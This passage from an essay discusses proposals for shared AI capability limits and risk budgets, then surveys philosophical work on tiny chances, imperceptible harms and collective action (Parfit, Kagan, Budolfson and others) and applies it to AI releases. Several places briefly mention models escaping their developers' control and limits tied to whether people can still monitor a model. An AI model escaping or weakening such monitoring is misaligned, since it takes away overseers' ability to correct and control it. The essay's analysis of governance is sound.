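In November 2026, the leading developers themselves began asking for shared limits. On 22 November, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed perplexity as a common measure in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). Perplexity describes how well a model predicts the next piece of a text, and lower values are better. *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*, in The Free Press Journal, reports that the logarithm of perplexity on OpenAI's main test was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, and that the company saw powerful abilities in mathematics and cybersecurity emerge below 0.8. Pachocki wants developers to agree on a first limit that none will pass until they reach a definite milestone in monitoring AI behaviour, and to agree on a series of further limits later.

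Eight days later, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman made this the company's position in *People must remain in control of the future*. They propose limits on how intelligent AI may become relative to people. These limits could rise as safety techniques and human abilities improve, but developers would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each capability threshold. They say the test for the first threshold should focus on whether people can still monitor the model. Altman and Brockman complain that OpenAI now makes important safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals follow comparable standards, and that pausing work on its most capable models in September hurt its competitive position.

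The essay doesn't give a number for the first limit, set a date or name a body to enforce it. Its common limits would apply equally to every developer, as with Anthropic's recommendations for the whole industry, but they wouldn't limit the sector's total. Fifty developers could each build a model just below the threshold and all comply.

The same is true of the legislation that Amodei outlined on the same day. According to The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*, it would let the government temporarily halt models that have become too powerful to contain easily, and require developers to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to build its successors. The waiting period comes close to a limit on quantity, because even if training took no time, each developer could use its newest model to build the next one only about four to six times a year. It wouldn't restrict the number of developers.

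Others want a single limit that covers everyone. In September, a statement published by the New York State Assembly (2026) called on the laboratories to negotiate a pacing framework together, with independent verification. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban superintelligent AI, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). An effective ban would set the American risk allowance for such systems at zero, leaving nothing to divide. Risk from less capable models and from other countries would remain.

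### Rationing something that nobody can measure

The main objection to budgets of this kind is that AI risk can't yet be measured well enough to ration. Koessler and colleagues call current estimates highly unreliable and say the estimates should inform decisions but not determine them. They also warn that a strict threshold would give companies a reason to produce low estimates.

The difficulty is worse for very small numbers. Suppose three experts put the risk of a release at 1 in 1,000, 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000. Only the last figure fits the allowance in the toy budget. The average, about 1 in 2,700, depends almost entirely on the most worried expert. If the developer gets that expert replaced by someone who agrees with the middle one, the average falls to about 1 in 14,000, even though the model is the same. AI Futures Project proposes taking a weighted average of estimates from outside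 assessors who have the same access as employees, using the same weights for every company. It expects companies to pressure the assessors.

A regulator can limit something easier to observe than risk, such as the number of high-risk training runs. Reducing that number lowers the total risk even if nobody knows the risk of each run. Suppose the regulator's best guess is that a run above a certain size carries a 1 in 10,000 chance of catastrophe. The yearly budget of 1 in 5,000 then allows the whole sector two such runs. If the guess is ten times too low, the cumulative risk over fifty years is about 9.5 per cent instead of 1 per cent. That is a serious failure, but twenty runs a year at the same risk per run would have produced 63 per cent.

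This assumes that each run stays as dangerous as before. Developers with only two runs to share would probably make them as large as possible, just as fishing crews limited to a certain number of days at sea have bought more powerful boats. They could also move the work to kinds of run that the cap doesn't cover. Something like this happened within OpenAI, by its own figures. In the week after it put its Astra model under stricter security in August 2026, the computing power for models of that class fell by 59 per cent, but use by other classes rose and offset about 85 per cent of the drop, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*. The other work may well have been safer.

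Capability limits avoid this problem if the measure is good, because a developer can't escape them by training differently. But perplexity has obvious gaps as a measure. Mint's *Explained* lists several that Pachocki concedes, including that developers use different test data and that letting a model reason step by step makes it far more capable without improving its score. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports that Microsoft's head of AI has also said the laboratories' scores aren't directly comparable. Limits on computing power, by contrast, would miss gains from using that power more efficiently. A METR employee quoted by Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that much of the recent acceleration seems to come from such gains.

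Limits could also be based on computing power or the age of models. AI Futures Project suggests that companies use at least 70 per cent of their computing power to serve outside customers and 25 per cent for safety research whose results they publish, which would leave 5 per cent for making models more capable. Auditors wouldn't have to decide what counts as safety research, because a company that used the safety share to improve its models would have to publish the results, giving them to its competitors. Another suggestion is to let companies use only models at least nine months old for AI research. In the group's own modelling, the nine-month rule slows progress more at high levels of capability, where the group thinks extra time is most valuable, while fixed shares of computing power delay progress mostly at earlier stages.

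None of these substitutes measures the total risk. A regulator that allows two runs a year still needs at least a rough idea of how dangerous a run is to justify choosing two rather than ten. But a rough idea is enough to begin with, and an ordinary auditor can count runs or check computing records. AI Futures Project recommends starting with the simplest limits and moving to a direct limit on risk once outside assessors can support one.

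## Parfit on tiny chances and imperceptible harms

A developer told to stay within a budget may still ask why its own 1 in 100,000 risk should matter. The best-known reply to this kind of question is the third chapter of Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984), which discusses cases where many people each do something small and each believes that it makes no difference. Parfit thought such people were making one or more of five "mistakes in moral mathematics".

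| Mistake | What someone who makes it believes | Main cases | Effects at issue |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | When people act together, each produces a share of the total benefit | The miners | Certain and large |
| Second | If an act is right or wrong because of its effects, only the effects of that particular act matter | Two gunmen | Certain and large, but overdetermined |
| Third | Extremely small chances have no moral significance | Voters, nuclear engineers | Unlikely and large |
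| Fourth | Very small effects on others can't make an act right or wrong | Fishermen, commuters | Certain and very small |
| Fifth | Effects that nobody could notice can't make an act right or wrong | Drops of Water, Harmless Torturers | Certain and imperceptible |

The third mistake concerns probability and bears most directly on catastrophe. The fourth and fifth concern harms that are certain but tiny.

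### The miners and the gunmen

Floodwater is rising around a hundred miners in a shaft. If four people stand on a platform, their weight will raise a lift and save all the miners. Four people are ready to do this. A fifth could join them, or go elsewhere and save ten other people alone.

On the share-of-the-total view, five rescuers who together save a hundred miners save twenty each. The fifth rescuer should therefore join the others on the platform rather than save ten people elsewhere. But the other four would have saved all the miners without the fifth, so those ten people would die needlessly.

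One could try to repair the view by subtracting from the fifth person's share whatever that person takes from the others' shares. Each of the other four drops from 25 lives to 20, a total loss of 20, which cancels the fifth person's own share of 20. This gives the right answer here but the wrong one in a second rescue, where only four people can reach the platform and one of them could save fifty lives elsewhere. Her share of the hundred is 25, so she should apparently leave, and the miners drown. To fix this, she must also count the 75 lives that her presence adds to the other three shares. Each of the four then counts as saving all hundred, so the view no longer divides the lives saved into shares.

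Parfit replaces it with a comparison. An act benefits people if they end up better off than they would have been without it, and harms them if they end up worse off. Benefits measured in this way needn't add up to the total. The four rescuers' contributions come to 400 lives, although there are only a hundred miners. (The marginal risks of the three very dangerous developers, earlier, erred in the other direction and came to about a tenth of the total.)

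The comparison creates a problem when two gunmen, X and Y, shoot someone at the same moment and either bullet alone would have killed him. The victim would have died even if X had not fired, and the same is true of Y, so neither harmed him. Yet it is absurd to conclude that neither did wrong. Parfit argues that this conclusion follows only if we make the second mistake and consider each shot separately. An act that harms nobody may still be wrong because it is one of a set of acts that together harm people.

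This raises the question of who belongs to the set. The victim would have lived if X, Y and Fred Astaire had all acted differently, but Astaire had nothing to do with the death. Parfit therefore picks the smallest group whose members could have prevented the harm by all acting differently, which here is X and Y. The rule can pick out more than one group. If five people stand on the platform when four are enough, any two of them could have made the rescue fail by staying away, and there are ten such pairs.

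### A one-in-a-million chance

The usual example of a negligible chance is the chance of deciding an election. In *Correspondence*, a letter to a philosophy journal, Parfit (1981) used political scientists' estimate that a voter in a large, closely contested American state has about a 1 in 100 million chance of deciding who becomes president. Suppose the better candidate's victory would benefit the country's roughly 200 million people by an average of $10 each. The total benefit is $2 billion, and a 1 in 100 million chance of producing it is worth $20. A vote is then worth casting if it costs the voter and others less than that. More generally, someone who cares equally about everybody should vote if the average benefit is more than half the cost of voting.

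Whether voting is worthwhile depends on the estimated chance that one vote will change the result. Some writers have put this chance so low that no benefit could justify voting. *Utilitarianism and Voting*, a later essay, traces one such estimate to a model in which an electoral upset is as unlikely as a one-in-a-million event happening 442 times in a row. With a better model, the chance is often greater than 1 in N, where N is the number of voters. This roughly matches the figure in the letter.

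Parfit concedes that a one-in-a-million risk to a single life may not be worth thinking about. But he says a nuclear engineer should certainly think about an equally small chance of killing a million people, and should also think about a tiny chance that will be taken very many times. Suppose there are a hundred reactors, each with a hundred components, and each component has a one-in-a-million chance of failing catastrophically on any day. (The numbers of reactors and components are invented.) That makes 10,000 such chances a day and a million in a hundred days, so the probability of at least one catastrophe in that time is about 63 per cent.

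High stakes and repetition are different reasons to take a small chance seriously, and they apply to different people. In the toy example, a release that might kill everyone causes 80,000 expected deaths, which gives its developer a reason to hesitate even if nobody else ever releases anything. Repetition is mainly an objection to a rule, such as one that lets engineers or developers ignore every chance below some threshold. The other 999 releases show what happens when everyone follows the rule, but they hardly change how much risk this one adds if the risks are small and independent.

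Parfit writes that if the stakes are very high, "no chance, however small, should be ignored", which is a stronger claim than the reactor and toy cases require. Taken literally, it would oblige Pascal to think seriously about the mugger's offer. A chance of 1 in 100,000 is far larger than the probabilities that make the mugger's case so puzzling, and one can take it into account without having a view about chances of one in a quadrillion.

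### Drops of water and harmless torturers

Parfit also considers effects that are certain but very small. A commuter who drives instead of taking the bus saves himself some time but delays a thousand other people by two seconds each, which adds up to over half an hour. Most drivers would regard two seconds as too trivial to matter morally, and if they all act on that view, everyone is late every day. Parfit's fishermen reason similarly about a lake. Each catches as much as he can, which only trivially reduces any other fisherman's catch. After a few seasons none of them can feed his children, though none ever did anything he believed to be wrong.

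In the Drops of Water case, the effects are too small to notice. A thousand wounded men lie in the desert with agonising thirst. A thousand other people each have a pint of water, which they can pour into a cart for the wounded to share equally. Each pint gives each man an extra thousandth of a pint. A hundred people have already poured, so every man will get at least a tenth of a pint. We are to suppose that beyond this amount, none of the men could tell whether he had drunk another thousandth. The other 900 people should obviously pour in their pints, since together they would greatly relieve the men's thirst, but somebody who makes the fifth mistake can't explain why any of them should.

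The men share the water, so no particular man would go without if one person kept his pint. We therefore can't avoid the problem by saying that each pint goes to one man. But if the cart were already full and an extra pint ran down a drain, a latecomer would have no reason to pour.

Parfit's Harmless Torturers case is the same, with harm instead of benefit. In what Parfit calls the Bad Old Days, a thousand torturers each had one victim, and each turned the switch on his victim's machine a thousand times. No single turn made a noticeable difference, but by the end of the day each victim was in severe pain. Now each torturer presses a button that turns the switch once on each of the thousand machines. The victims suffer exactly as much as before, so the torturers are surely still acting wrongly, even though none of them makes anyone's pain noticeably worse.

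There are two possible explanations of why the torturers act wrongly. Perhaps each torturer adds a tiny amount to every victim's pain, and a thousand tiny amounts are as bad as one large one. Or perhaps each acts wrongly because he belongs to a group that together causes severe pain.

Parfit uses a further case to separate these explanations. One morning, only one torturer comes to work. The victims are already in about as much pain, from natural causes, as five hundred turns of the switch would have caused. He presses his button once. If the first explanation is correct, he does as much wrong as on any other day, but if only the group matters, he does none, because there is no group. Parfit was inclined to think that the torturer acts wrongly, but many people disagreed, so in the book he preferred to rely on what the group does.

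### How steps that change nothing can end in a worse state

Can a harm really be imperceptible? If not, then one drop of water does nothing for a thirsty man, and neither does the next. The trouble is that this seems to prove too much:

1. Someone's pain can't get better or worse if he couldn't possibly notice any difference.
2. If pain B is at least as bad as pain A, and pain C is at least as bad as pain B, then pain C is at least as bad as pain A.
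3. Once a man will get a tenth of a pint, he couldn't notice an extra thousandth.
4. So his pain when 101 people pour is at least as bad as when 100 do, his pain when 102 pour is at least as bad as when 101 do, and so on up to 1,000.
5. So his pain after a whole pint is at least as bad as after a tenth of a pint.

The conclusion is absurd, so at least one of the first three steps must be false. The third only describes the case, and if a thousandth of a pint is noticeable, one can make the drops smaller. Parfit rejects the first. He thinks a pain is worse, in the sense that matters morally, if the person minds it more or more strongly wants it to stop. People make small mistakes about their other experiences, so they could also make them about how bad a pain is.

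An analogy with a pair of scales may make this easier to accept. Suppose the scales tip only when one pan is more than a gram heavier than the other, and each bean weighs half a gram. A hundred beans balance 101, which balance 102, and so on, but a hundred beans don't balance a thousand. Every bean adds weight, but the scales are too crude to register a single bean. If a victim's awareness of his pain is like the scales, the first step is false, which resolves the puzzle.

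Pain may not be like weight. A bean has a weight whether or not anybody weighs it, but many people think pain is just how it feels to the person who has it. Anyone who thinks this will probably keep the first step and give up the second, which philosophers call transitivity. They must then accept that a thousand presses can together make the pain much worse even though no single press makes it worse. But they should still condemn the torturers, because of what the presses do together. This was a strength of Parfit's position in 1984, because he could reject the fifth mistake whichever step his readers gave up.

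### Shrader-Frechette's objections

Shrader-Frechette (1987), in *Parfit and Mistakes in Moral Mathematics*, agrees that we shouldn't ignore such acts but thinks Parfit's argument is poor. One of her objections is that it treats all harm as pain. Torturers and men dying of thirst are unusual examples. More typical cases are painless, such as exposure to a low dose of a dangerous chemical, and in these the victim's feelings are little evidence of whether anyone has harmed him.

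She also objects to blaming people for the effects of a set of acts, because we rarely know which other acts in the set have taken place. Officials and companies can exploit this by claiming that the other acts never happened. Her example is the roughly 400,000 American servicemen exposed to fallout from nuclear tests between 1951 and 1962. Thousands of them or their survivors claimed that the radiation had caused injury or death, but courts awarded benefits to only ten, because claimants struggled to prove that all the exposures needed to cause the damage had taken place.

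Her third complaint is that Parfit sorts acts into harmful and harmless ones and leaves out risk. This is unfair to the chapter as a whole, which discusses tiny chances at length and mentions a dose of radiation that causes cancer years later, but it is a reasonable criticism of his torturers example. Shrader-Frechette suggests that each turn of the switch moves the victim closer to the point where he will feel more pain or suffer damage. Each turn therefore raises the probability of harm, which on her account is already a way of harming him. Radiation regulators reason like this when they assign a risk of cancer to every dose, however small.

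Shrader-Frechette accepts the first step of the puzzle, but only because she counts a change as perceptible if instruments could measure it. By that standard a thousandth of a pint is perceptible, so the puzzle does not arise. She and Parfit disagree less than it seems, since both think that one can harm somebody who notices nothing. She also asks how we could know that "at least as bad as" is transitive for pains if people can be wrong about their own pain. This is harder for Parfit to answer, because he has no instrument to check whether victims are right about their pain.

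Her proposal turns an imperceptible harm into a small chance of a perceptible one, and so turns the fifth mistake into the third. This works well for pollution, where one more dose might start a cancer. It works less well for the torturers as Parfit describes them, because no single turn ever takes the victim from one noticeable level of pain to the next. Later writers have given much more weight to the idea that one contribution might cross a threshold.

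### Why Parfit withdrew the second mistake

Four years after the book, in an unfinished draft called *What We Together Do*, Parfit (1988) wrote that the second mistake had been his own. He had claimed that we sometimes have to appeal to the effects of what a group does together, but he now thought "we never need to appeal to these effects".

His reason depends on the difference between what would turn out best and what a person should do given the evidence. Suppose some miners are equally likely to be in shaft A or shaft B, and we have time to close only one of three floodgates. Closing the first saves ten lives if the miners are in A and none if they are in B. The second does the reverse. The third saves nine either way. We should close the third, which saves nine lives on average instead of five, even though we know that closing one of the other two would save ten.

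This removes most of the need to treat the gunmen as a group. If neither knew about the other, each expected to kill the victim, which is enough to make each shot wrong. If they planned it together, each made the other more likely to shoot. The only difficult case is when they had no plan and each was certain that the other would fire. Parfit then has to ask about their motives, because he can't object to the effects of either shot.

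Many cases of pollution resemble the gunmen, because enough people already pollute to do all the damage. If polluters lose nothing by stopping and there is any chance that enough others will stop too, each of them should stop. If stopping requires a sacrifice and the others carry on, a polluter who stops may only make things slightly worse. AI developers make the same argument about pausing alone.

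For the torturers, Parfit went back to the explanation he had privately preferred, that each torturer adds a little to every victim's pain. He gave a new version of the single torturer case, in which a torturer's innocent nephew visits on a holiday and gets the chance to press the button. The machines are already half primed. His uncle tells him that lightning did it, but perhaps the uncle's colleagues did. The nephew's press does the same thing to the same victims either way, so the moral objection to it should be the same.

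The notes for a missing section of the draft add two arguments against relying on groups. First, we have to pick out the people whose acts have some real effect to say who belongs to a group, so we are already looking at single acts. Second, we might measure the strength of each member's reason by giving each a share of the total, but this is acceptable only if the average effect equals the effect of one more act. Thinking about the group can still help people take their own small effects seriously. Parfit also suggests imagining that all the pollution from one's own car falls on one person, which makes the same total harm much harder to dismiss.

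The new position is simpler but offers fewer grounds for condemning the torturers. In 1984, readers who denied that pain could get imperceptibly worse could still condemn the torturers as a group. By 1988 Parfit had dropped that option, and in the draft he defends the existence of imperceptible pain only by saying that he still believes in it. Such readers could turn to Shrader-Frechette's account of risk, but only if they think each press might cause harm somebody could detect.

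### Petersson's rescue of the second mistake

Other philosophers had doubts about the second mistake too. Eggleston (2003), in *Does Participation Matter?*, argued that Parfit was inconsistent to reject shares of a total while letting mere membership of a group make an act wrong. Petersson (2004), in *The Second Mistake in Moral Mathematics is Not About the Worth of Mere Participation*, replied that one can keep the verdict on the gunmen without giving membership any moral weight.

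He first points out that the pair of shots may not harm the victim by Parfit's own test. If X and Y had not both fired, perhaps neither would have, but it is at least as natural to suppose that one of them still would have, and then the victim would have died anyway. So it is doubtful that the group harmed the victim.

On Petersson's account, each shot is wrong because that shot itself set off a process that would have killed the victim unless something else killed him first. An act can therefore tend to cause harm even when it makes no difference to whether the harm happens. He compares this to the case of a man who eats bad salmon and then has an unrelated brain haemorrhage, which kills him at exactly the moment the poison would have. Both were bad for him, though either one alone would have killed him at that moment, and it would be strange to say that the haemorrhage participated in anything.

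This also explains how we know whom to blame when there is no organised group. The cod off Newfoundland collapsed, perhaps after so much overfishing that no single boat made a difference. Even if the fishermen had no shared plan or union, we count a particular man among those responsible because his fishing was of a kind that tended to deplete the cod.

Petersson claims only to show what people must accept if they think the second mistake really is a mistake, not that they are right to think so. A critic can still ask why a tendency should matter if it changed nothing. Petersson answers that, other things being equal, the tendency counts against an act, though a good effect can outweigh it. That seems right about X if he could have achieved the same good without firing at anyone. It is less clear how much the tendency should count when avoiding it would mean giving up a lot.

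So the first mistake is still a mistake, and the argument about small chances is unaffected because it never depended on groups. The fourth is still a mistake for anyone who accepts that many small losses can add up to a large one. The fifth is now a mistake only if pain can get imperceptibly worse or if we treat risk as harm. The second, as originally stated, is no longer a mistake. Petersson's version of it is most useful in the one case that the 1988 draft handles badly, where each person knows for certain that the harm will happen without him.

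### Small chances are not small harms

The AI developers behind the 1,000 toy releases differ from Parfit's harmless torturers, who each add a little to a harm that they cause together. At the end of the torturers' day, every victim is certainly in severe pain, and each torturer has contributed to it. After all 1,000 releases, there is a 99 per cent chance that no catastrophe has happened, and if one has, a single release may have caused all of it.

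It would be equally misleading to call a release a drop in the ocean, because any one of the toy releases could cause the whole catastrophe, while a drop only ever adds a tiny amount. Everyone would notice the catastrophe, so one can object to a release without settling whether harms can be imperceptible. Parfit himself observed that one can plausibly say that an imperceptible benefit is not a benefit, but not that a very small chance is not a chance.

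The difference also matters to people sceptical about adding up trivial harms. Someone who thinks that no number of two-second delays is as bad as one death has a reason to doubt some arguments about the fourth and fifth mistakes. But that view gives a developer no reason to dismiss the risk that a release might kill billions of people, because none of those deaths is trivial.

AI can also do harm that is tiny but certain. Suppose the answers that a popular chatbot gives 100 million people each day become less accurate, by an amount too small for any of them to detect. The Drops of Water is a good model for this. A de minimis threshold for probabilities would not exclude the harm, because its probability is 1, but a rule that ignored imperceptible effects would exclude it completely. The rule about imperceptible effects would not excuse a small chance of catastrophe.

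## Whether one contribution makes a difference

A developer deciding whether to release a model can ask what would go better if it withheld the model. Contributions can produce a catastrophe in at least four ways, and the answer differs for each.

| Pattern | Example | What changes if one developer holds back |
|---|---|---|
| Independent chances | Each model might escape its developer's control for reasons of its own | The total risk falls by almost the whole of that model's risk |
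| Threshold | A power grid fails once too many automated systems react to prices in the same way | Usually nothing, occasionally everything |
| Gradual wear | Each new use of AI leaves people slightly less able to run their own institutions | A little less wear, perhaps too little to notice |
| Overdetermination | Several developers publish equally dangerous models, and an attacker needs only one | Nothing, unless the others hold back too |

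One model can fit several of these patterns, so its developer may need a different answer for each danger.

### Independent chances

Suppose a release has a 1 in a million chance of killing all eight billion people alive. Multiplying the two gives 8,000 expected deaths. This is an average, not a prediction, because the release will almost certainly kill nobody. If a million separate worlds each took this chance once, about one would lose everybody.

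The developer can't defend its release by pointing out that many others are releasing models too. The philosopher Kagan (2011), in *Do I Make a Difference?*, mostly discusses harms that depend on how many people act, but he notes that the size of the group is irrelevant if each person has a fixed chance of triggering a disaster whatever the others do.

The calculation assumes that the 1 in a million is the difference in risk between releasing the model and not releasing it, after allowing for any dangers the model reduces and any rivals it provokes into hurrying. It also assumes that the catastrophe is unlikely to happen anyway. If other dangers carry an independent 10 per cent chance of killing everyone first, the result falls to 7,200. It becomes small only if the other risks are very large, as they were for the third of the three dangerous developers.

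It also treats a tiny chance of eight billion deaths as exactly as bad as 8,000 certain deaths. People who care about future generations may think the tiny chance is worse, while those who discount small probabilities will think it matters less.

Finally, somebody has to estimate the chance, and nobody can do that accurately. But the estimate would have to be 8,000 times too high before the expected toll fell to one death. An error that large is possible, though a developer can't just assume it has made one. (The 8,000 deaths don't settle whether to release the model, either. A medical model that would save 100,000 lives might be worth the risk.)

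Most such releases will harm nobody. Kagan thinks consequentialists, who judge acts by their results, should still condemn an act whose expected results are bad. He leaves open exactly what this condemnation means when the actual results are good.

### Chickens, crates and thresholds

Kagan's main example is a butcher who, after every 25 chickens he sells, orders a crate of 25 more, which a factory farm then raises and kills. A shopper who doesn't know how many chickens the butcher has sold has a 1 in 25 chance of triggering an order for 25. On average that comes to one chicken per purchase, the same as if the butcher ordered one chicken after every sale. If the crates held 100, the chance would be 1 in 100 and the order would be for 100 chickens, so the average would still be one.

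Kagan then corrects a detail by noting that a purchase's effect depends on the day's total. Suppose 67 people buy chickens in a day, so the butcher orders two crates. If any one of them had stayed away, he would have sold 66 and still ordered two. Even the fiftieth buyer makes no difference, because the next customer would have triggered the order instead. But if exactly 75 people buy, each makes a difference of 25 chickens. For a shopper who doesn't know the total, the chance that it is a multiple of 25 is 1 in 25, so the expected effect is again one chicken.

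A shopper who somehow knows that exactly 66 other people will buy can be sure that one more purchase does no harm. Kagan accepts that consequentialists could then object to the purchase only because of any influence it has on what other people do.

The same reasoning can apply to AI. Suppose 1,000 companies are each deciding whether to let AI systems buy electricity for them. The systems all react to prices in the same way, and if too many companies use them, the grid fails and 50,000 people die. If the number of companies needed to cause the failure is equally likely to be anything from 1 to 1,000, each company that joins has a 1 in 1,000 chance of triggering it. Each therefore adds 50 expected deaths, however many others join.

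### Budolfson's buffers

Kagan's argument depends on people not knowing how close the threshold is. Budolfson (2018), in *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism*, objects that they often know something about this. He imagines Richard, who prints 20,000 paper T-shirts every month and always sells between 14,000 and 16,000. If he ever sold more than 18,000, he would print 25,000 the next month. For one purchase to cause one extra shirt on average, it would need a 1 in 5,000 chance of triggering the larger print run. But a buyer who knows Richard's sales record can be practically certain that he won't sell exactly 18,001.

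Budolfson thinks real supply chains are full of buffers like Richard's spare shirts. Wholesalers sell surplus meat for dog food, and ranchers may respond to bad market conditions by feeding their cattle less instead of breeding fewer. He argues that even a small buffer, if reliable, can absorb the effect of a single purchase.

The effect of buffers on the grid example depends on how many companies join. Suppose engineers establish that the limit is somewhere between 801 and 1,000:

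| What companies know | Chance that one company tips the grid | Expected deaths one company adds | Average per company that joins |
|---|---|---|---|
| The limit could be anywhere from 1 to 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 50 | 50 |
| The limit is above 800, and 350 companies will join | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The limit is above 800, and 900 companies will join | 1 in 200 | 250 | 28 |

So Budolfson is right that one contribution's expected effect needn't equal the average effect, but it can be larger as well as smaller. When 900 companies join, each adds about nine times the average.

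When only 350 companies join, the grid is safe, so the buffer excuses the whole group as well as each company. *When is inefficacy objectionable* (2020) suggests more generally that the best arguments that one person shouldn't bother to change their behaviour are equally arguments that the group shouldn't bother. If so, buffers don't produce the puzzling case in which everyone's conduct is harmful but no one person has a reason to change.

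Hedden, in *Consequentialism and Collective Action*, defends Kagan more directly. He argues that buffers space thresholds further apart rather than removing them, so crossing one generally has a larger effect. Budolfson denies that the effect grows enough to compensate for the lower chance of crossing one. He says a tiny change in the price of beef would hardly change the number of cattle that ranchers breed. Hedden replies that this considers only the short term, and that lower profits may eventually lead some ranchers to leave the business.

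Hedden also points out that knowing a buffer exists isn't enough. The T-shirt buyer knows where the threshold is and how many shirts Richard usually sells, but not even experts on the chicken industry could say where its thresholds are. Hedden concedes that the expected effect could be close to nil if somebody designed a system to keep demand away from its threshold, but he sees little reason to expect that in large markets with many independent producers.

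A grid operator might well maintain such a margin. For AI catastrophes, nobody knows where most of the thresholds are, and nobody manages the whole industry's distance from them, so it is hard for a developer to claim that a buffer will absorb its contribution. However, the figure of 50 deaths assumes that every possible position of the threshold is equally likely, and not knowing where the threshold is doesn't show that.

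### Harms that seem to have no trigger

Kagan's argument works only if at least one contribution makes a noticeable difference. In Parfit's torture case, where each press of a button adds too little current for the victim to feel, no press seems to. Kagan answers that such cases are impossible. Suppose we ask the victim "Are you in pain?" after every press. He says no at the start and yes at the end, so his answer must change after some press, and that press must have made him feel different.

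The philosopher Julia Nefsky objected to this argument in 2011. Barnett, in *No Free Lunch*, explains that her objection covers two versions of it:

- If the argument is about the pain itself, it resembles a proof that pulling out one hair must at some point make a man bald. This is a famous puzzle, the sorites paradox, and many philosophers deny that it shows any such sharp boundary.
- If the argument is about the victim's answers, it assumes that they track his sensations perfectly. His answer might change between two steps that feel the same.

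In *Small Impacts and Imperceptible Effects*, Spiekermann (2014) agrees with Nefsky that a victim could consistently say both that the current step feels just like the last one and that it has become painful.

Barnett tries to show in a different way that small contributions matter. Ten thousand thirsty travellers stand on a staircase, one on each step, and every step has a canteen. The canteen on the bottom step holds one drop of water, the next holds two, and so on up to 10,000 drops, which make a pint. The traveller at the bottom suggests that she move to the top while everyone else moves down one step. She would gain almost a pint and everyone else would lose one drop, so if a single drop can't affect anyone's suffering, the move reduces the total. But there is still one traveller on each step, with the same canteens, so if all the travellers suffer from thirst in the same way, the total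 can't have fallen. Barnett concludes that one drop must be able to make a difference.

This seems stronger than Kagan's argument because it doesn't rely on what anyone says about their pain. Hedden reaches a similar conclusion by distinguishing equal pains from pains that a person can't tell apart, much as in the earlier analogy of beans on crude scales. He allows that there may be no definite fact about which press makes the pain worse, but maintains that at least one does.

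This dispute matters much less for catastrophes that kill people. A death toll rises in whole numbers, so if adding contributions one at a time eventually raises it, at least one of them must raise it by at least one death. Cases without a trigger are more of a problem for harms that come in degrees, such as a loss of trust or political influence.

### Gradual wear

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes decisive risk, the single sudden catastrophe people often imagine, from accumulative risk. In accumulative risk, many smaller disruptions weaken economic and political systems until some event sets off an irreversible collapse.

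*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, describes how people could slowly lose influence over society without any AI system seizing power. Economies and governments serve people partly because they depend on people's work and cooperation. If AI replaces more of that work and cooperation, institutions may have less reason to respond to what people want. Losing economic influence can also weaken people's political and cultural influence, which makes the economic loss harder to reverse. Kulveit and colleagues fear that the loss of influence could become permanent, even though each step might look sensible to the company or ministry that took it.

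Both accounts seem to combine additive harm with thresholds. Kagan separates what the contributions change directly, such as the current in a torture machine, from the resulting harm, such as the pain. In gradual disempowerment, each step adds to the share of work and decisions that AI takes over. Some of the harm may also grow in steps, since people can lose influence over one office or industry at a time. But if the loss is permanent, there is a threshold after which people can no longer recover their influence, even if nobody could say exactly when they crossed it.

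Accumulative risk also has a threshold, because a weakened society collapses only when a shock is too severe for it. But nobody knows how severe the next shock will be, so each additional bit of weakening raises the chance of collapse. Suppose 1,000 new uses of AI together raise a country's yearly chance of collapse from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100. If the collapse would kill 10 million people, expected deaths rise from 10,000 to 100,000 a year, and each new use adds an average of 90 a year.

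That makes gradual wear look much like a series of independent chances, except that each contribution affects how dangerous the next one is. Once a country is fragile, a further use of AI might add far more than 90 expected deaths. Repairing the country's institutions would lower the risk from all such uses.

For cases where no single contribution has a noticeable effect, Spiekermann suggests looking at the smallest groups of contributions that would make a noticeable difference together. Suppose several torturers can each press a button that slightly increases a victim's pain, and the victim never notices one more press but always notices two. A torturer who presses once may then contribute to a harm that the victim will feel if another torturer also presses. On Spiekermann's view, this is enough to make the press wrong, as long as there is some chance that the other torturer will press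 and some chance that he won't.

Spiekermann thinks the last torturer may press his button if the other 999 are already down and nobody can release them. He also thinks a man may pour a pint of water into a flood whose size is already fixed. By his standard, a company that automates another department contributes to wear while other companies' decisions are still open, but might not once they are all irreversible. Spiekermann presents this only as a sketch and doesn't explain how to divide the harm among overlapping groups, so his account gives the company a reason to hold back but doesn't show how strong that reason is.

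A loss of influence may not need this solution, though. Kagan doubts that pain can be imperceptible, but he allows that people may be imperceptibly worse off in ways that don't depend on how they feel. Losing influence is plausibly one of these ways, since a citizen can have slightly less say over a decision without noticing. If so, even a tiny step towards disempowerment does a little harm.

### When others would cause the harm anyway

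Suppose five developers have each built a model that would let an attacker kill a million people if anyone published it. One published model is enough for the attack, and publishing more would not add to the deaths. A developer that withholds its model therefore saves lives only if the other four withhold theirs too.

| What the other four will do | Chance that all four hold back | Expected lives saved by the fifth |
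|---|---|---|
| All certainly publish | 0 | 0 |
| Each has a separate 90% chance of publishing | 1 in 10,000 | 100 |
| Each has a separate 50% chance of publishing | 1 in 16 | 62,500 |
| 90% chance that all publish, 10% chance that all hold back | 1 in 10 | 100,000 |

If the others are certain to publish, holding back achieves nothing. If they might all hold back too, it has some expected benefit, but how much depends on whether they decide separately. In both the second and fourth rows, each of the four other developers is 90 per cent likely to publish, but holding back saves a thousand times as many expected lives if they will all make the same choice as it does if they decide separately. They could all make the same choice if they are about to sign an agreement or if a government may ban publication. A developer that considers each rival separately and concludes that each will "almost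 certainly" publish may therefore badly underestimate the value of holding back.

The table also treats the others' choices as independent of the fifth developer's. If holding back makes an agreement more likely, it saves more lives than the table shows.

### Helping without making the difference

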